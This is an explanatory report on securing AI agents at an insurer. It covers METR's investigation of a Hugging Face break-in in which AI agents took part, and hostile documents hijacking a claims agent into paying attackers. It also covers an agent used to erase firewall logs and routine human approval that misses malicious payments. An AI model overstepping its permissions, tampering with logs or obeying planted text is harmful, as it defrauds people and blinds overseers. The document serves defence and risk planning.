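METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, these investigators should be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. METR's work on the Hugging Face break-in fell short of this. OpenAI limited the investigation to the week of the attack and gave the three researchers a few days in its offices, the Indian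 Express reports.

There were so many records that the researchers also had to rely on AI. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected one. METR's chief scientist told the Indian Express that the AI analysis accepted the agents' own reasoning too readily. The October practices advise investigators to have people verify the key facts and to cross-check with models from another family. These checks are sensible, but a second model could also accept the agents' reasoning too readily.

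### What a case can prove

One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. Before the police tip, someone planning a test with live internet access might have dismissed the risk to uninvolved organisations as far-fetched. A case also shows how the incident happened, so the insurer can check each step against its own systems. After Drift, for example, it can ask which tokens its chatbot's seller holds and which addresses they can be used from.

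Individual cases cannot show how often such incidents happen. METR documented 44 incidents at major developers before the Hugging Face break-in, but without the number of agent runs, that count does not give a rate. The known cases also depend on which organisations detect and disclose incidents. All three cases without an attacker come from two AI developers that published their findings, whereas an insurer whose agent did something similar might never notice.

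Lebanon24 mentions one figure with a denominator, six incidents that one laboratory disclosed in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. At this rate, a claims agent that handled 20,000 letters a year would have 0.85 incidents a year. But the estimate would be useless for planning, because evaluations may contain harder or stranger tasks than claims letters, and the count includes only incidents the laboratory found. An incident that stays hidden for 72 days is missing from any count made during that time.

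It is just as hard to show that a framework would have prevented a particular incident. OpenAI already had an isolated environment, monitoring tools and people on call, so an assessor who checked only whether these existed could have given it a good rating in June. OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. This is plausible, but OpenAI is judging its own safeguards, and an alert would have helped only if somebody had stopped the test. The October practices fit the break-in well partly because the agencies wrote them afterwards.

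Okta's experience suggests that incident reports would be more useful if they also covered organisations that avoided harm. Most describe only those where an attack succeeded, so readers cannot see which controls made a difference elsewhere. After a theft like the one at Salesloft, a reporting scheme could also collect the account settings of companies that had the same chatbot and lost nothing. Some would have escaped by luck, but if most had restricted their tokens and most of the victims had not, the insurer would have a much stronger reason to restrict its own.

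## A strategy worked through for one organisation

The insurer builds its strategy in the usual order, from inventory to review. Its leadership wants to keep the claims agent if the insurer can reduce the risk enough.

### Inventory and ranking

The insurer knows about its chatbot, staff assistant and claims agent because it bought or built them. To find other tools, the security team checks which AI services company devices connect to and looks for AI subscriptions in expense claims. It also asks staff what they use and promises not to punish honest answers. The list will probably be long. ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know* cites Microsoft research in which 71 per cent of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, and more than half said they did so every week.

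Suppose the team finds that claims handlers paste foreign-language letters into a free chatbot to translate them. A ban alone would probably not stop this. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from 'shadow AI'* reports that staff often turn to unapproved tools because the approved ones don't meet their needs or the rules are unclear or too strict. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says that organisations can't hope to block every AI tool and should talk openly with staff about the ones they want. The insurer therefore buys a translation service whose contract forbids the provider to keep the letters. It then explains to staff why the free chatbot is a problem before blocking it.

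The team ranks each system by how much text it reads from outsiders, how sensitive its data is and what it can do by itself.

| Rank | System | Text from outsiders | Sensitive data | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims agent | Claimants' letters and photographs | Claims and medical files | Pays money |
| 2 | Staff assistant | Any email sent to an employee | Everything the employee can open | Drafts text, and may load outside images |
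| 3 | Free translation chatbot | Claimants' letters | Whatever staff paste in | None |
| 4 | Public chatbot | Visitors' questions | None, once the fraud threshold is out of its system prompt | None |

Adding up points for the three columns would mislead, because hostile text does little damage in a system that has no secrets and cannot act. The public chatbot ranks last even though it reads text from more strangers than any other system. The translation chatbot ranks third, but the insurer deals with it first because replacing it takes only a few days.

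### Target state

The NCSC's interim advice from August 2026 recommends deciding how much autonomy an agent needs before choosing its controls. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the options: a person approves each action beforehand (human in the loop), a person watches and can intervene (human on the loop), or nobody reviews the agent's actions (human out of the loop).

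The insurer's claims agent reads letters, checks them against the insurer's records and prepares payments. It may pay up to a fixed total for each claim without approval while an employee monitors it, but only to the account already on the customer's file. Above that total, an employee approves every payment. The agent has its own login and can open only the claim it is working on. It can connect only to the claims inbox, the customer records, the payment system and the model provider. The NCSC's strictest level of network restriction allows no outside connections and requires a locally hosted model. The insurer rents its model, so it uses the short list of permitted connections instead.

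Letting the agent pay claims goes against the advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, so the leadership records in writing why it is going ahead. It can still follow their advice on pace. According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, the agencies want organisations to deploy agents in stages and put reversibility and containment before efficiency until standards mature. For the first three months, the insurer's agent only recommends payments. It then makes payments during office hours, when staff can notice problems. It starts working at night and at weekends only after the controls have proved effective, as the NCSC suggests.

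The targets for the other systems are simpler. The staff assistant is not allowed to load external images, and the insurer corrects folder permissions before giving the assistant to more departments. The chatbot's system prompt contains nothing confidential.

### Ten controls and the evidence for them

| Control | Framework that includes it | Strongest kind of evidence | Main gap in the evidence |
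|---|---|---|---|
| Quick patching and reduced exposure | Cyber Essentials | Insurance data and scans of live systems | Covers ordinary IT, not models |
| Separate agent identities | Cyber AI Profile | Incident reports | No rate of incidents with and without it |
| Least privilege | Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53 | Experiments on agents, and insurance data on ordinary accounts | The strongest attackers were not part of the experiments |
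| Payment limits | SP 800-53, under access enforcement | Theory, since the model's output cannot change the limit | No comparison of losses |
| Human approval | SP 800-53, under access enforcement | Incident reports | No figures on how many bad payments people catch |
| Output filtering | SP 800-53 | Experiments | Covers exact copies of secrets, not paraphrases |
| Model-level filters | SP 800-53, under input checks | Experiments, mostly unfavourable | Adaptive attackers often get past them |
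| Adaptive testing | UK code of practice, under testing | Experiments | Finds more weaknesses, but may not reduce losses |
| Logs the agent cannot reach | US incident practices of October 2026 | Incident reports | Helps investigators more than it prevents harm |
| Staff rules and training | Cyber AI Profile | Insurance data on ordinary security training | Says little about AI tools |

Patching and reducing exposure come first in the budget because they have the best evidence and protect every system the insurer owns. They also close some of the usual ways in. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began with an exploited public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or an exploited remote service, according to NCSC figures in ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. The NCSC's November plan against autonomous hacking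 tools also includes a cheap measure that Infosecurity Magazine describes as tripwires placed where no legitimate user would go. The insurer could create a file for a fictitious customer and alert the security team whenever a person or program, including the claims agent, opens it.

Payment limits and least privilege come next. Nobody has compared losses with and without payment limits, but the insurer can easily test whether they work. Model-level filters come last, and the insurer should buy one only if it is cheap and the agent can still finish ordinary claims with it switched on.

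The logs need protection from the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a malicious insider who asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The insurer's payment system and network gateway therefore write their logs to storage that the agent's login cannot change.

The law firm CMS expects an AI policy alone to have little effect on shadow AI, and advises employers to add training and a way of dealing with breaches. The approved translation service will probably do more to keep letters out of free chatbots than the rule against using those chatbots.

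### Choosing the payment limit

Suppose 120 hostile documents a year reach the claims agent and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of success. The insurer should expect an average of 0.6 successful attacks a year (120 × 0.005). If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.995¹²⁰, or 45 per cent.

If the agent may pay up to €50,000 on a claim without approval, a successful attacker will ask for about that much. With an average of 0.6 successful attacks a year, the expected yearly loss is 0.6 × €50,000, or €30,000. With a limit of €1,000, it is €600. The agent is just as easy to trick, so the chance of at least one success in a year is still 45 per cent, but each success costs a fiftieth as much.

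The 0.5 per cent success rate is the least certain number here. If attackers succeed ten times as often, the insurer should expect six successes a year, and at least one is almost certain. The expected loss rises to €300,000 with the high limit and €6,000 with the low one.

A low limit also costs staff time. Suppose the insurer handles 12,000 claims a year, of which 4,800 are above €1,000, 600 are above €10,000 and none is above €50,000. If each approval takes five minutes of an employee's time at €40 an hour, the yearly costs are as follows:

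| Limit per claim | Approvals | Loss at 0.5% success | Total | Loss at 5% success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50,000 | €0 | €30,000 | €30,000 | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| €10,000 | €2,000 | €6,000 | €8,000 | €60,000 | €62,000 |
| €1,000 | €16,000 | €600 | €16,600 | €6,000 | €22,000 |

At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, the €10,000 limit is the cheapest, but above about 1.3 per cent the €1,000 limit is cheaper. The insurer does not know whether its rate is above or below 1.3 per cent. It should start at €1,000, because choosing that limit when the rate is 0.5 per cent wastes €8,600 a year, while choosing €10,000 when the rate is 5 per cent wastes €40,000. It could raise the limit after about 230 varied attacks on its own agent have all failed, since that many independent failures would make a rate above 1.3 per cent unlikely.

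The limit applies to the total paid on each claim, so splitting a payment no longer avoids it. A fraudster could still spread an attack over many small claims, so the payment system also caps the agent's unapproved payments each day.

### Approval that becomes routine

These figures assume that employees catch every bad payment above the limit. They would handle 4,800 approvals a year, or about 19 each working day. At 0.6 successful attacks a year, they would see a payment caused by an attack about once every 20 months. People are bad at staying alert for something that rare. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) lists "oversight fatigue" among the risks of using AI, but does not estimate its size.

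Suppose employees wrongly approve 10 per cent of malicious payments. An attacker who asks for €50,000 then gets €5,000 on average, which is better than a guaranteed €1,000. The insurer's expected loss from attacks rises from €600 to €3,000 a year. The attacker does better by asking for the full €50,000 whenever employees wrongly approve more than 2 per cent of malicious payments.

Human review does sometimes work. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that in July 2026 researchers in a UK government-backed assessment found 19 instances, across ten evaluation runs, of agents taking actions that involved real people or organisations. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* says the incident report named human review as critical to limiting the damage. This one case doesn't show how well a claims department would review requests after already approving many that day.

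The insurer can make it harder for employees to approve payments out of habit. The approval screen should show the amount, the account and the surveyor's estimate from the insurer's own records, because text hidden in a letter can distort the agent's summary. The insurer can also plant five false payments a month among the real ones, which the payment system blocks even if somebody approves them. If employees approve six of the year's 60 false payments, they are missing about one in ten. The insurer could then raise the limit, so that employees have fewer payments to check and more time for each. With a limit of €10,000, they would check two or three a day.

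### Refusing a use

The claims department will soon ask for the agent to do more. If it wants the agent to change a customer's bank details when a letter requests it, the insurer should refuse. The agent may pay only into the account on file, so if it could edit the file, it could pay anybody. The insurer should also refuse to let the agent send medical reports to outside experts. A bank can sometimes recall a payment, but nobody can recall a report that a stranger has read, and medical data has no equivalent of a payment limit. In both cases the agent can prepare the change or message for an employee to make or send.

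Uses that pass this check still need people responsible for them. The NCSC advises organisations to settle who owns an agent, who approves its actions, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. If the department that wants an agent can't name those people, the insurer should delay deploying it.

Some tasks don't need an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that organisations consider simplifying or dropping low-value processes, which may be less risky than automating them with an agent. If the insurer pays for broken windscreens from a fixed price list, ordinary software can settle those claims from a web form without a language model.

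### Tests, suppliers and incidents

Before launch, the insurer hires professional testers to attack the agent adaptively. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the non-profit CREST has introduced a standard, with independent assessment, for firms that test the security of AI systems. Accreditation is some evidence of a firm's methods and skills, but a short test by an accredited firm can still miss a weakness.

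The contract with the model provider should include:

- 30 days' notice before the model changes, with the old version available in the meantime
- a ban on training with the insurer's claims, and a date for deleting them
- notice of any suspected security incident within 24 hours
- access keys that work only from the insurer's own network addresses
- results of adaptive tests, with the number of attempts

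A large provider may refuse to negotiate, and the insurer then has to make up for whatever the contract lacks. If the provider won't give notice of model changes, for example, the insurer could run its own set of test letters every week.

The incident plan begins with stopping the agent. The NCSC advises that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug", and Turner notes that this may mean cutting the agent's network access and its link to the model as well as ending the program. Stopping the agent quickly reduces the loss, but the payment limit matters more. If a hijacked agent pays a claim every ten minutes and the insurer needs an hour to stop it, six more payments go out, costing at most €6,000 with the low limit and €300,000 with the high one. In an NCSC statement on recent incidents, Ollie Whitehouse also warned that detection after the fact would not be enough.

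Any claims manager on duty can stop the agent without asking permission, but only the chief risk officer can restart it. The insurer wants stopping to be the easier decision because on-call staff at OpenAI had let a test continue after an alert. After the agent stops, staff ask the bank to recall the payments. They also preserve the logs and check every claim that the same document or stored note could have affected. Employees process claims by hand in the meantime, so the insurer has to keep enough people who know how.

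The plan also needs dates and triggers for review. The NCSC wants organisations to reassess regularly whether an agent's autonomy still suits their tolerance for risk, according to Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The insurer reviews its strategy every year, and also whenever one of these things happens:

- The provider changes the model.
- Somebody gives the agent a new tool or new data.
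- An attack succeeds, in a test or for real.
- The insurer finds more than ten letters with hidden text in a month, the rate assumed in the calculation.
- Employees approve two planted payments in a quarter.

Until the review is finished, the agent goes back to recommending payments. Deciding this in advance means the claims department doesn't have to argue about it during a backlog.

### Which defensive tasks to automate

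The insurer's security team could also use AI in its own work, but attackers can use it more freely. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, explains Chismon's reasoning. An attacker's tool gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and a failed attempt usually costs little. A defender's tool has no such signal and works on live systems, so a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the very outage it should prevent. Chismon set out the argument in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, along with a method for judging which actions to automate. It considers an action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. For four of the insurer's tasks, the judgements might look like this:

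| Task | Reach | Impact of a mistake | Criticality of the system | Predictability | Reversibility | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise threat reports | Readers only | A misled analyst | Low | Fair | Easy | Automate |
| Disconnect one laptop after a strong alert | One device | One person stops work | Usually low | Good | Minutes | Automate, except for a few key staff |
| Update the payment system | All claims | Payments stop | High | Fair | Only with a tested way back | A person approves |
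| Change a firewall rule | Many systems | Customers or staff lose access | High | Poor | Quick, once somebody finds the cause | A person approves |

The lowest-risk tasks are often those where the AI advises a person, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. Chismon also says that researchers still have to work out how to prove that an apparently low-risk action really is low-risk, so for now the ratings are judgements. In Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders, UK official warns*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs suggests approving classes of small, reversible actions in advance, with tested ways to undo them. This suits the laptop example, since an alert at three in the morning can't wait for a meeting to approve the response.

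Defensive AI belongs in the inventory too. A tool that sorts alerts reads text that intruders can write, such as a made-up user name in a log. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's examples, a model with fairly broad permissions studies an organisation's whole network and finds chains of small weaknesses that together would let an intruder in. An intruder could use those findings to attack the network, so the insurer should rank such a tool beside the claims agent.

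Finding more weaknesses is useful only if somebody fixes them. In a pilot described in the UK government's *When AI leaves the lab*, the flaws that AI found still had to be queued for repair. If a scan gives the insurer 200 findings and its staff can repair ten a week, the repairs will take 20 weeks. The insurer should pay for more repair work before another scan.

### A small firm with no security team

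An example is an insurance broker with eight employees and an AI assistant that came with its email. Nobody there can run adaptive tests or watch logs, so the broker should choose uses of AI that need neither. It builds no agents, and an employee makes every payment. The broker makes ten payments a day, so an agent would save less than an hour.

Most of the broker's plan is ordinary IT. Three of the twelve safeguards on CACR's short list also limit what the assistant can reveal: giving staff access only to the files they need, deleting data after a set time, and removing unauthorised software every month. The broker can switch on automatic updates and multi-factor login in an afternoon. If it is British, it can get a Cyber Essentials certificate, with the free insurance, and use the NCSC's Cyber Action Toolkit, which is for sole traders and small organisations, according to HSToday's *Cyberattacks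 Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says*.

*What NCSC said this month*, a reading of the NCSC's advice by the small consultancy Steelwise, suggests writing down what an agent can reach, what it can change and what stops it. The broker can do this for its assistant on one page. The assistant can reach all staff mail and the shared client folder, but it can change only drafts. The office manager can switch it off in the settings. The page lists where to find that setting and the phone numbers of the bank and the IT support company.

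The broker can't negotiate with a large software company, but it can compare products before it buys and choose one that lets it block outside images and disconnect folders. If it later wants an agent that sends money, it should first get a price for an outside test, which may well cost more than the agent would save.
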